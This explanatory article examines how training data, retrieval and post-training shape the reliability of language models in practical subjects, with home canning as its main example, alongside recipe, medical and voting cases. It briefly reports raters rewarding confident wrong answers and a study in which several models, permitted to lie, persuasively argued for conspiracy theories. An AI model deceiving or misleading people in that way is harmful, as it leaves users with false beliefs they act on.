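# Garbage in, garbage out in generative AI: how training data limits reliability in specialised subjects

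## What "garbage in, garbage out" means for a language model

"Garbage in, garbage out" is a saying from computing that means a machine given faulty input will produce faulty output, however well it works. People now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to write by processing enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and the quality of that text is very uneven. In practical subjects such as cooking, a model sometimes makes a confident error, meaning that it gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. The error may well come from something in the training text. But the saying dates from machines that worked quite differently, and it fits a language model only loosely.

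### Origin of the phrase

The idea is older than the phrase. In 1864, Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, recalled that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether a machine given the wrong figures would produce the right answers. He wrote that he could not understand "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question".

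Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022), a collection of early printed uses, begins with an article about US Army computer specialists, published in Indiana's *Hammond Times* on 10 November 1957. William Mellin, an Army programmer, applies the phrase to sloppy programming, which he says leads to an incorrect answer because the machine "can't think for itself". Today's usual sense, bad data, appears in a Virginia newspaper story of October 1961 about the information that staff fed to a naval supply centre's computer.

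Many people credit the phrase instead to George Fuechsel, an instructor at IBM. In a 2004 blog comment, he said he came up with it in 1958 or 1959 while teaching customers to use an IBM computer. That is later than the newspaper article, and Fuechsel himself was asking whether he had coined the phrase. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces how the claim then spread. An anonymous contributor added it to Wikipedia in August 2007, and within a month another editor marked it as needing a citation. Three years later a printed book repeated the claim, and in 2011 the Wikipedia page cited that book as support. Eventually at least five books told a similar story, with very little evidence behind their agreement. This is a small example of a shared error, a mistake that many sources repeat, so adding more text does not average it out.

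### From a calculator to a language model

"Garbage in, garbage out" applies exactly to a pocket calculator. Typing 71 instead of 17 gives the same wrong result every time, and correcting that number fixes it. A language model has no single number to correct. Its training text may give different times for processing a jar of green beans in a government table, a 1970s cookbook, dozens of blogs and a forum argument. The model's answer depends on how often each version appears, the text around it, and what the developer did afterwards. One bad page among thousands of good ones may have no effect, but a mistake on most of the pages will probably persist in the model. A model can also give a wrong answer when its training text is correct, by combining two true statements that do not belong together.

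Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a corpus, which may contain trillions of words of text, and the model works through it, repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next piece of text slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If half the pages continue "process the beans for" with one figure and half with another, the model predicts best by giving each figure some probability. It normally keeps no record of which page a figure came from. Large amounts of bad input enter at this stage from recipe sites, scanned cookbooks, forum threads and, by now, pages written by other models.

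Post-training covers the later stages, in which examples and feedback shape how the model answers. People write sample answers for it to imitate, or compare two of its answers and mark the better one, though other models now do much of this marking. Post-training uses much less text than the corpus contains, but it strongly affects tone and abstention, meaning whether the model declines to answer or says "I don't know". Bad input at this stage may reflect raters' tastes as much as factual errors. For example, a rater who has never canned anything may prefer a short, definite but wrong processing time to a correct answer that begins by asking about altitude, and enough ratings like this will train a model to give short, definite answers.

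Retrieval takes place after training. A search system fetches documents for each question and passes both to the model, without changing the model's parameters. An assistant with retrieval can use a page published last week and show the user which page it used, but its answers depend on what the search returns. The page may be a blog post whose recipe no laboratory has tested. Or the page may be sound, but the search system may have split it into passages, so the model receives a processing time without the heading that gave the jar size.

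The user's question is an input too. Anding (2022), in *An Assessment of Canning Practices among Food Preservation Workshop Participants during COVID-19*, surveyed 280 people who attended workshops in Texas. Of the 148 who had canned food recently, 90 reported at least one unsafe method, such as processing vegetables in boiling water. Workshop participants are not a representative sample of home canners, but many users could plausibly have the same habits and ask an assistant, "How many minutes should I boil my jars of green beans?" That question rests on the false premise that boiling is safe, so a model that answers with a number of minutes is wrong even if all its training data was correct.

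### What makes home canning safe

Home canning, which means sealing food in jars and heating it so that it keeps on a shelf, illustrates these faults well. The correct answers come from laboratories, but many of the answers on the web do not. In the United States, the main public sources of research-based answers are the extension services, through which state universities bring research to households and farms, and the National Center for Home Food Preservation at the University of Georgia.

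The danger is botulism. Weisskirch (2026) explains in *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right* that the soil bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* forms dormant spores that survive harsh conditions. With little oxygen, little acid, and enough moisture and warmth, the spores germinate and the bacteria produce a toxin that paralyses muscles, in the worst cases those used for breathing. A sealed jar of beans on a shelf meets all these conditions, and the food may look, smell and taste normal.

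Acidity therefore determines the canning method. Chemists measure it as pH, with lower numbers meaning more acid, and Penn State Extension's *Time, Temperature, and Pressure in Canning Foods* puts the dividing line at 4.6. Most fruits and pickles fall below it. Botulism spores will not grow in them, so boiling water is enough to kill the moulds, yeasts and bacteria that remain. Vegetables, meats and soups are above the line, so the heat has to destroy the spores. Boiling water is too slow for this to be practical. It stays at 212°F (100°C) at sea level, and destroying the spores at that temperature would take 7 to 11 hours, according to National Center figures that Weisskirch cites.

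A pressure canner solves this problem. It is a sealed pot in which steam builds up pressure, which makes water boil at a higher temperature. North Dakota State University's guide *Pressure Can It Right!* (2026) gives boiling points of 227°F at 5 pounds per square inch, 239°F at 10 and 250°F (121°C) at 15. Low-acid food needs about 240°F. The user must first let steam drive the air out of the canner, because trapped air insulates the jars.

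Technicians determine by experiment how long the jars must stay at that temperature. Penn State Extension's *Use Validated Recipes to Preserve Foods* describes the usual method. Technicians pass temperature probes through the lids into the food and record readings as the jars heat, to find the cold spot, the place in the jar that warms most slowly. They then take more readings there and calculate how long the process must last to kill enough of the target organism. The time depends on the size and shape of the jar, the size of the pieces, the thickness of the liquid and the starting temperature. For example, heat moves faster through liquid than through a purée, so it isn't safe to use a time for whole vegetables on mashed ones.

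In *Recap from the National Extension Association of Family and Consumer Sciences conference*, Casulli, the National Center's process authority (the expert who decides whether a heating process is adequate), gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the calculation shows that jars in the coldest part of the canner need 17 minutes and 38 seconds. The published recipe will call for 20 minutes, because that is easier to remember. A home canner then calls to say that the jars had only 18. An adviser with the test data could reply that the food is safe, with 22 seconds to spare. But recipes hardly ever come with their test data, so the adviser has to tell the caller to throw the food away. "Tested" thus means that the number is based on a measurement, but the text of a language model's training data can contain the same "20" whether somebody tested it or guessed it.

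A tested process depends on jar size and altitude. Heat has further to travel in a quart jar than in a pint, so green beans need 25 minutes in quarts and 20 in pints. Water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes, so food processed in boiling water needs more time, usually 5 extra minutes for fruit between 1,001 and 3,000 feet. In a pressure canner, the time stays the same but the pressure must be higher. The following settings for green beans come from Penn State Extension's *Let's Preserve* series, and the National Center for Home Food Preservation's vegetable table has the same processing times.

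| Altitude (feet) | Canner with a dial gauge (pounds) | Canner with a weighted gauge (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 11 | 10 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 11 | 15 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 12 | 15 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 13 | 15 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 14 | 15 |

A complete answer about green beans therefore needs the jar size, the altitude and the type of canner, and most people who ask will mention none of them.

### Kinds of faulty text

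Faulty text is training text that is false, outdated, untested, or true only in a context that is now missing. Some of these faults are easier to detect than others.

Plainly false text, such as advice to boil low-acid vegetables "longer" instead of pressure canning them, is the easiest to recognise, at least for someone who has the right answer. Good sources also contain false text. Penn State Extension's green bean page labels the 14-pound column "0-8,000 ft", while the service's general guide gives 6,001 to 8,000. At worst, this misprint would lead someone near sea level to overcook the beans. An error of the same size that led to undercooking could leave live spores in the jar, and a filter that accepted every page on the site would let either error through.

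Outdated text was once good advice, sometimes official advice, and it still looks authoritative. This is why extension services warn against canning recipes from before 1994. Penn State Extension's *Update Canning Recipes* explains that research in the late 1980s led to revised US Department of Agriculture instructions. Many processing times were lengthened so that enough heat would reach the coldest part of the jar. Most of the times in earlier books are too short to control spoilage organisms. The older books also leave out the lemon juice or citric acid that tomatoes need, and some recommend pouring hot jam into jars and waiting for the lids to pop.

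Illinois Extension's *Credible Food Preservation Resources* and University of New Hampshire Cooperative Extension's *What to Look for When Determining the Safety of Home Canning Recipes* give the same cut-off, and both cite the Penn State article. The warning is sensible, but the three pages share one origin, and a model trained on them has the claim in its training data three times. Repetition strengthens a correct claim just as it strengthened the Fuechsel story.

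Canning recipes published after 1994 may also be out of date. Penn State Extension's *Why Some Old Canning Recipes Are No Longer Safe* uses successive editions of a standard handbook, *So Easy to Preserve*, to show how guidance has changed. The handbook's chapters on canning fruit no longer include white peaches and elderberries, because newer research found that both have a pH above 4.6.

Untested text is harder to judge because it may be right, but nobody has checked. In *Adherence of Food Blog Salsa Recipes to Home Canning Guidelines*, Savoie and Perry (2019) had four raters compare 56 salsa posts from 43 food blogs with the official guidance. The posts left out most of the guidelines, according to UMaine Extension's *The Missing Ingredient*. Salsa is risky to can because it mixes acidic tomatoes with low-acid onions and peppers, and its safety in boiling water depends on the proportions.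 Language models now produce untested text too. In Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026), the food safety specialist Christi Evans warns that AI-generated information on preserving food "looks reliable" when it may not be.

Experience does little to weed out such recipes. Weisskirch reports that US laboratories confirmed a median of only 19 cases of foodborne botulism a year between 2001 and 2017, and that about 5 percent of patients died. Someone can therefore use an unsafe method for decades without harm and truthfully say so online. Preserving Food at Home's *Why Can’t I Just Guess at a Process Time for Canning?* (2014), a post on the National Center's blog, points out that such luck lasts only until the first bad batch. The web thus accumulates sincere testimony for bad methods, and too few people have been harmed by them to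 outweigh it.

The most awkward kind of garbage is text that was true in its original context but misleads once a condition is left out. Health authorities recommend boiling home-canned low-acid food for 10 minutes after opening the jar, plus a minute for each additional 1,000 feet of altitude. This destroys any toxin in food that is about to be eaten, but it does not destroy spores. If the advice is shortened to "boil green beans for 10 minutes to prevent botulism", it becomes a dangerous instruction for canning. Smaller conditions are just as easily lost. When a tested recipe calls for lemon juice, the National Center for Home Food Preservation means bottled juice from concentrate, the only kind for which a federal standard guarantees a minimum acidity, but someone copying the recipe may well write only "lemon juice". Even an extension service article, Hall's (2026) *Canning 101* from the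 University of Arkansas, lists peaches among the high-acid foods suitable for boiling water canning without mentioning that white peaches are an exception.

### Missing text

Some wrong answers come from gaps in the training data rather than from faulty text. White peaches, for example, are too low in acid for boiling-water canning, and Penn State Extension reports that no pressure process is available for them, so it advises freezing them. The training data therefore has no correct canning time for a model to learn. If asked, the model may still give a time based on yellow peaches or a low-acid vegetable, and its answer will read like any other recipe.

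Such gaps are common because testing a process is slow and expensive, which Penn State Extension gives as the reason there are fewer approved recipes than people would like. In other cases the knowledge exists but has never reached the web, like the laboratory data behind most published processing times. Deleting bad pages doesn't help with either problem, but laboratories could help with the second by releasing their data. If nobody has tested a food, the model should abstain, preferably giving the reason and a safe alternative such as freezing.

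## Confident errors in cooking and other practical subjects

Few of the best-known cases of chatbots giving bad practical advice support the common explanation that the models learned from rubbish on the web. A wrong answer may also come from a page that a search system fetched, from something the user typed, or from the way the model combined individually true statements. Cleaning the training data would fix none of these faults, so it helps to find out what the system was given, what it produced and who checked the answer before blaming the training data.

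### Glue on pizza

The most famous piece of bad cooking advice from an AI system dates from May 2024, when Google had just begun showing AI Overviews to users across the United States. These short machine-written answers appear above the ordinary search results, and one advised a user whose cheese kept sliding off the pizza to mix non-toxic glue into the sauce. Readers soon traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier.

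AI Overviews summarise pages that Google's search system finds, so the answer didn't depend on whether the joke was also in the model's training data. A model trained on flawless text could still have recommended glue if it summarised a joke as though it were serious.

Later events suggest that retrieval was the more likely cause. In June, Fortune (2024) reported a finding by the technology site The Verge that a search for how much glue to add to pizza still produced the same advice, but now cited a Business Insider article about the blunder. The article was only weeks old, so it was very unlikely to have been in the training data. It accurately reported that Google's system had recommended glue, but the model dropped that context and used the article to support the recommendation.

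### Baking times and machine-written recipes

By November 2025 the reported errors were less absurd and harder to spot. Bloomberg interviewed 22 independent food creators, according to Tangermann's *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*. One of them was Eb Gargano, who writes the blog Easy Peasy Foodie. According to The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025), Google's summary combined parts of her Christmas cake recipe with parts of other people's, and anyone following it would have baked a 6-inch cake for 3 to 4 hours at 160°C (320°F). Search Engine Land quotes Gargano as saying, "You'd end up with charcoal!" She was judging from experience, and there is no sign that anyone tested the instructions by baking the cake.

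The model probably introduced the error when it combined the retrieved pages. Large fruit cakes need several hours in a cool oven, so the 3 to 4 hours may have come from a correct recipe for a bigger tin. If so, each number in the summary was correct in its original recipe. This is a guess, because nobody has published the passages the model received. Home canning offers many opportunities for the same mistake. A model that took the jar size from one page and the processing time from another could tell someone to process quarts of green beans for 20 minutes, which is the time for pints.

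Bloggers call such blends "Frankenstein recipes", but they have a commercial interest in the matter. Search Engine Land reports that many of the creators had lost 30 to 80 percent of their traffic from Google, and Gargano's was down 40 percent on the year before. Google told Bloomberg that the summaries are "a helpful starting point" and that people still click through to the recipes. Neither side gave a count of errors, so their statements don't show how often the summaries are wrong.

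Bloomberg's other finding does concern training data, mostly for future models. Machine-written recipes have spread across Pinterest, Facebook and Etsy, where readers find them hard to distinguish from recipes that somebody has cooked. Someone with a chatbot can publish a recipe without cooking it. By contrast, the family behind the blog The Woks of Life tests a recipe up to 40 times, and all four members must approve it before publication, according to OPB's *AI can generate recipes that can be deadly* (2024).

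Both recipes end up as a list of ingredients and numbered steps. A search system can retrieve the untested one today, and a developer may add it to a training corpus next year. The web had plenty of untested recipes before chatbots, as Savoie and Perry's survey of salsa posts showed, but language models have made it much easier to produce more. If testing recipes stops being profitable, people may also publish fewer tested ones.

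### Bleach in the ingredients

A dangerous recipe can start with the ingredients a user enters, as an older case shows. In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, a web tool that wrote recipes for leftovers. According to TechHQ's *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy*, it ran on ChatGPT-3.5. That model is now very old. Customers entered three or more ingredients, and the NZ Herald reported that the bot used only those.

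Liam Hehir, a political commentator, entered water, bleach and ammonia. The bot returned a recipe for an "aromatic water mix", a chilled drink that would have given off poisonous gas. Other customers then entered household products and got recipes including "bleach-infused rice surprise" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*.

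Faulty training text is unlikely to explain this error, because warnings against mixing bleach with ammonia are all over the web and the model had almost certainly processed many of them during training. The problem began with the ingredients entered, which the tool did not block. Checking them against a list of permitted foods would have kept bleach from reaching the model. Pak'nSave relied instead on a notice that the recipes "are not reviewed by a human being" and that the company did not vouch for a meal being "suitable for consumption", Gizmodo reported.

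By the time the company retired the bot in March 2025, it had produced about 88,300 different recipes, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023, later updated). The notorious ones came from people who were trying to make it fail, so they reveal very little about what a customer with leftover rice and half a cabbage would have received. They do show the model accepting the false premise that everything on the list was food. Hehir knew that bleach was not food, but a home canner who asks how long to boil green beans relies on a false premise in good faith.

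TechHQ, the Irish Examiner and many other outlets mistakenly called the gas chlorine in their coverage. Mixing bleach and ammonia mainly produces chloramines, which are also poisonous, while chlorine gas comes from mixing bleach with an acid. The safety advice is the same, but if a model were trained on those articles, its training data would repeat the chemistry error many times.

### Can readers recognise a bad recipe?

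A wrong quantity in a recipe with plausible ingredients is harder to notice than an ingredient such as bleach, and a study at Utah State University shows that a reader's approval is little evidence that the quantities are right. *AI Recipe Blog Is Evaluated Similarly to a Recipe Blog* (Kraus, Bevan, Moore Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two blogs aimed at college students. Students on a food literacy course wrote one as an assignment, and the researchers made the other with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers chose the recipe titles, had the model write the posts, and edited the introductions to resemble the students' style. They left the ingredients, amounts and cooking times unchanged, and did not cook any of the recipes.

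Between October and December 2023, an online survey randomly assigned 948 students to one blog or the other. It asked them to view at least two recipes, but not to cook them. They then rated the blog from 1 to 5.

| What the students rated | Student-written blog (456 raters) | AI blog (492 raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-friendly | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Easy to prepare | 4.13 | 4.08 |
| Quick to prepare | 3.69 | 3.62 |
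| Uses common ingredients | 3.37 | 3.29 |
| Plan to cook the recipes at home | 3.45 | 3.57 |

Only the difference in budget-friendliness was statistically significant, and it may have had little to do with the model. Kraus and colleagues think it probably arose because some of the titles they chose called for expensive ingredients such as salmon.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the two blogs appealed about equally to the students who took part. They were a small, self-selected group, about 5 percent of those who received the email invitation. The study could not show whether the food was any good, because nobody made it. "Easy to prepare" was a prediction from reading the page. A recipe with twice the right amount of baking soda would look just as easy, and its author's confident tone might make it look easier.

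Ratings of this kind could favour unsafe canning recipes. Boiling jars of green beans for 10 minutes is quicker and easier than the tested process, and it needs cheaper equipment. Readers who didn't know about botulism would have good reason to score a post recommending it higher on almost every question in the survey.

Many participants understood the limitation. Asked how they would feel about a recipe site if they knew AI had written it, about 43 percent said it would make no difference, nearly as many said they would be less willing to use it, and only 4.4 percent said they would be more willing. In their comments, participants most often said that AI cannot taste and that people should create or test the recipes. One called an AI recipe a draft that lacks the reputation that comes from "repeated trials".

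The paper concludes that most consumers can identify AI-generated content, but it reports no test of this. Some participants wrote that they had suspected the content was AI-generated, and others that they were surprised. A disclosure label would at least show readers who wrote a recipe, but not whether anybody had cooked it, which many of them wanted to know.

### Recipes that people cooked

When people cook AI recipes, the results are often decent. In 2024 Dan Souza of America's Test Kitchen, a company that develops recipes through repeated trials, compared its chocolate chip cookie recipe with ones from ChatGPT and DishGen, an AI recipe generator. He and journalists from the US broadcaster NPR tasted the results. The AI cookies were "pretty good but a little boring", according to WKAR's *Can AI make better chocolate chip cookie recipes than humans?*. A variation meant to be chewier came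 out too chewy. The Test Kitchen's cookies had crisp edges and a nutty flavour, partly because its recipe calls for browning the butter first.

This was an informal tasting of recipes from old models, but Souza's explanation of the blandness is still useful. The two AI recipes were nearly identical, and both resembled the one on the back of a packet of Toll House chocolate chips, which is the source of most such recipes. He called the result "sort of an average output". The blandness came from the mix of recipes in the training data rather than from faulty text. The data contains thousands of ordinary cookie recipes and far fewer unusual ones, so a short request is most likely to produce an ordinary one.

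Souza also complained, more importantly for safety, that the same prompt gave him completely different recipes on different days. Such variation is expected, because chatbots normally choose each piece of text partly at random. It is annoying in a cookie recipe, but in a canning assistant it means that one user may get a correct answer and the next a wrong one.

AI did better in a more rigorous trial. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) trained a diffusion model, rather than a chatbot, on 2,216 burger recipes from the website Food.com. A diffusion model learns to recover real examples after the training program has scrambled them with random noise. It can then produce new examples from pure noise. One part of the burger model chose from 146 ingredients, and another set the quantities.

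The researchers generated a million recipes and looked for those that differed from the human ones in at least three ingredients, where a twofold change in quantity counted as a difference. They took the recipe the model had produced most often, on the theory that popular combinations taste good. A second burger had to differ in at least six ingredients. Then 101 people in a San Francisco restaurant tasted these two burgers, three other AI burgers and a McDonald's Big Mac without knowing which was which.

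On a scale from 1 to 7, both of the burgers chosen for taste scored 5.8 for flavour, against 5.4 for the Big Mac. The second of these also scored higher than the Big Mac for overall liking, 5.7 against 5.3. A mushroom burger chosen for its low environmental impact scored 4.8 overall, and a bean burger chosen for nutrition scored 3.8. Many tasters called the bean burger dry or bland.

Despite their faults, web recipes contained enough information to produce a burger that people liked. That is limited evidence that a cooking assistant would be reliable, because the model supplied only ingredients and quantities. An executive chef wrote the cooking instructions, and undercooking is one of the main hazards in a burger. The quantities were also rough. When the model predicted the amounts in recipes it had not encountered, it was off by an average of 101.9 grams. A burger can still turn out well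 with that sort of error, but in a salsa for canning it could be dangerous.

The original training data in *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (Tac and Kuhl, 2026) included few plant-based recipes, so Tac and Kuhl added 469 from another site, retrained the model and generated six new burgers. The new mushroom burger scored 5.3 overall, the same as the Big Mac in the earlier survey, but a savoury oat burger scored only 3.1.

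The mushroom burger's improvement from 4.8 to 5.3 may not be due to the extra data, because this time the chef also adjusted the quantities, and the two scores came from separate surveys. Tac and Kuhl say that they tested a person and a model working together. To isolate the effect of the data, they would have had to serve burgers from the old and new models to the same people, without the chef's corrections.

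Popularity is a good guide when people can quickly tell that a recipe is bad, as with the burgers. People who make a bad burger know within the hour, and they seldom make it again or recommend it. The common recipes on the web have therefore been roughly tested for taste, but not for the risk of botulism, which is too rare to give an unsafe recipe a bad reputation.

### Food-safety plans, farming and medicine

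Small food businesses face similar problems when they use AI to write required documents such as a hazard analysis, which identifies what could make a product unsafe and how to control it. In the University of Idaho bulletin *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2024) evaluated ChatGPT on a hazard-analysis plan, a policy on good manufacturing practices and a sanitation procedure. She judged that ChatGPT was flawed but saved time for people who know its limits.

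In February 2026, Verburg-Hamlett returned to the subject in *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (2026), which covers a supplier checklist, a pest-control programme and an internal audit programme. She reached much the same conclusion, that the drafts saved time but still contained enough inaccuracies to need careful review by an expert. Because she used different documents the second time, the two bulletins cannot show how much ChatGPT improved in between. They also give no grounds for blaming the errors on its training data. A draft may omit a hazard because the training text was wrong or because the user never mentioned that the product contains milk.

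An experienced food-safety manager can correct a draft faster than they could write one, but a first-time entrepreneur, who needs the draft more, is less able to find its mistakes.

Farming advice also depends on local conditions. In *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, a 2023 article in *Nature Food*, Tzachor and colleagues examined whether language models could do some of the work of farm advisers where there are too few. They had GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, generate technical advice for cassava growers in Nigeria. They found shortcomings and proposed that developers involve human experts throughout the design of such systems. A shortage of training text is a plausible cause, since the web has much less about cassava in Nigeria than about maize in Iowa, but a bad answer alone cannot confirm it.

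*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes the most serious case, in which a 60-year-old man wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online. After three months he was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors in the early twentieth century would have recognised the condition, because bromide was then a common ingredient in medicines. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*, a report on a different patient, lists psychiatric disturbances, tremors and an unsteady gait among the effects of bromide.

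Nobody knows exactly what the man asked or what ChatGPT answered, because his doctors never obtained the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an old version, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so both the training text and the answer may have been correct for a question about chemistry. The same answer is dangerous when the question is about food. This explanation is reasonable, but without the conversation nobody can confirm it, or show that faulty training text led to his poisoning.

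### Voting rules

The most recent tests of widely used chatbots concern elections. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI products. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), mentions one such answer, in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

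Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. The choice of chatbot affected accuracy more than the choice of question. That counts against a simple "garbage in" explanation, because the companies all train on much the same public web. Differences in retrieval, post-training and settings seem more likely causes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, blamed the settings, pointing out that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison with the web version had given similar results.

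Other 2026 studies produced very different figures. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48 percent. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, collected in January and February. In autumn 2025, the same organisation had found errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9 percent of Google's.

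Part of that perfect score reflects a change in Google's system. From about 2 February, it often answered election questions with only a list of links, which contained no statements that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept writing out its answers, so its improvement on these questions was real, but many of those answers were incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, it left out at least one declared candidate 88.9 percent of the time. The worst results came from Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more.

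ChatGPT made no factual errors in one test early in the year, but got one answer in ten wrong in another that autumn. It probably did not get worse at answering voting questions between the tests. The two groups asked different questions and marked the answers differently, so neither figure can be taken as ChatGPT's error rate on voting, let alone on canning.

In one encouraging result from the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned an official state election site 88.2 percent of the time when asked for the nearest polling place, compared with 33.6 percent for the other questions. It did not have the user's address and could not answer directly, so it referred the user to an official source. Similarly, a canning assistant that doesn't know the user's altitude can ask for it or point to the official table.

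### Exact numbers, local rules and late discovery

Canning, baking, farming and voting are hard for a language model because they all depend on exact quantities or dates. One wrong number may make a recipe useless, however good the other 300 words are, whereas an essay with one badly chosen word can still be good. The rest of the recipe can even do harm by making the wrong number look credible. Google's cake recipe, for example, gave a sensible oven temperature alongside a baking time that would ruin the cake.

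The right number also varies with place and time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, describes a test of six models on questions about ten US states. Voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and they may change from one election to the next. Canning rules similarly vary with altitude, and they changed with the 1994 revision. A page that is accurate for one place and time can therefore give the wrong answer to a reader in another. Adding pages from other places and earlier years makes that more likely.

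People often discover these mistakes only when they act on the answer. Someone who burns a cake knows the same afternoon and can leave an angry comment, which warns other readers and may eventually reach a training corpus. A voter given the wrong deadline finds out when it is too late to register. A home canner who underprocesses a batch of beans will usually never learn of the mistake.

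## How faulty text becomes a confident wrong answer

A language model learns a wrong canning time the same way it learns a right one. In a hypothetical corpus, 100 pages answer the same canning question. Sixty copy an outdated time of 25 minutes from an old handbook, and forty give the tested time of 40 minutes. A model that matches this corpus after training gives the outdated time a probability of 60 percent and the tested time 40 percent.

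Pretraining pushes the model towards this split because it reduces the model's average penalty. The penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text coming next. With the 60/40 split, the average is 0.67. A model that gave the tested time a probability of 90 percent would be much more useful to a home canner, but its average penalty would be 1.42, because it would predict badly on the sixty pages that give the outdated time. Further training would move it back towards the outdated time.

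The answer a user receives depends on how the system chooses from these probabilities. If it samples, picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, it gives the outdated time in 60 percent of its answers. If it always picks the most likely answer, it gives the outdated time in all of them. Doubling the corpus with the same mixture produces 120 pages with the outdated time and 80 without it, which changes neither result.

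Suppose instead that the sixty faulty pages contain independent mistakes, with each of twelve wrong times appearing on five pages. The tested time still has a probability of 40 percent, but no wrong time has more than 5 percent.

| The sixty faulty pages give | Wrong answers if the system samples | Wrong answers if it picks the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The same outdated time | 60% | 100% |
| Twelve different wrong times | 60% | 0% |

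So scattered errors average out only when the system picks the most likely answer. More text helps in that case, because many errors are then less likely to agree by chance. But wrong canning times are probably more often shared than scattered, since people copy recipes from handbooks and from each other.

### Testing shared and scattered errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus the mistakes were random. In another, every mistake on a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

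Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution 50 percent. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0 percent when the errors were random and 48.8 percent when they followed a consistent false rule. He attributes the small shortfall from 50 percent to the length of the solutions. Training thus slightly favoured correct solutions when the errors were unpredictable, but not when they followed a rule.

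The gap was wider when the models wrote out their most probable solution. After training with random errors, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 percent of the test problems, compared with 35.5 percent after training with the consistent rule. As in the table above, the random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, so the correct answer was often the most probable.

The results worsened as the false rule became more common. When it appeared in 60 percent of the solutions, the smallest models rated the false solution above the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 percent, they did so in 90 percent of pairs. The 72 and 90 percent figures are shares of pairs, not probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the 60 percent in the canning example.

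In one exception, the correct answer gained somewhat on a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, and he makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a model can learn the correct method from other problems. It can't work out an official processing time from other examples, so the truth may not have even this slight advantage in canning text.

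### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, studied whether models repeat errors that are common in web text. They used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text. To provoke such answers, they wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model, answered with a remark about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

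The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access managed 94 percent. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This would be expected if larger models learn popular mistakes better, along with everything else.

Lin and colleagues also considered whether the odd form of the questions had confused large models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models then did better. This is good evidence that the misconceptions caused much of the trouble. However, the researchers selected about half of the original questions by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58 percent is not an estimate of how often people received false answers.

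Post-training has since made models less likely to repeat a mistake just because it is popular. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the opposite of what we would expect if models simply imitated their training text. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories, even when its instructions allowed it to lie. Under the same instructions, several other leading models argued for the theories and persuaded people. They were much less persuasive when instructed to give only accurate information. What a model writes about a conspiracy theory therefore depends heavily on its post-training and instructions, and not only on how often the theory appears in the corpus.

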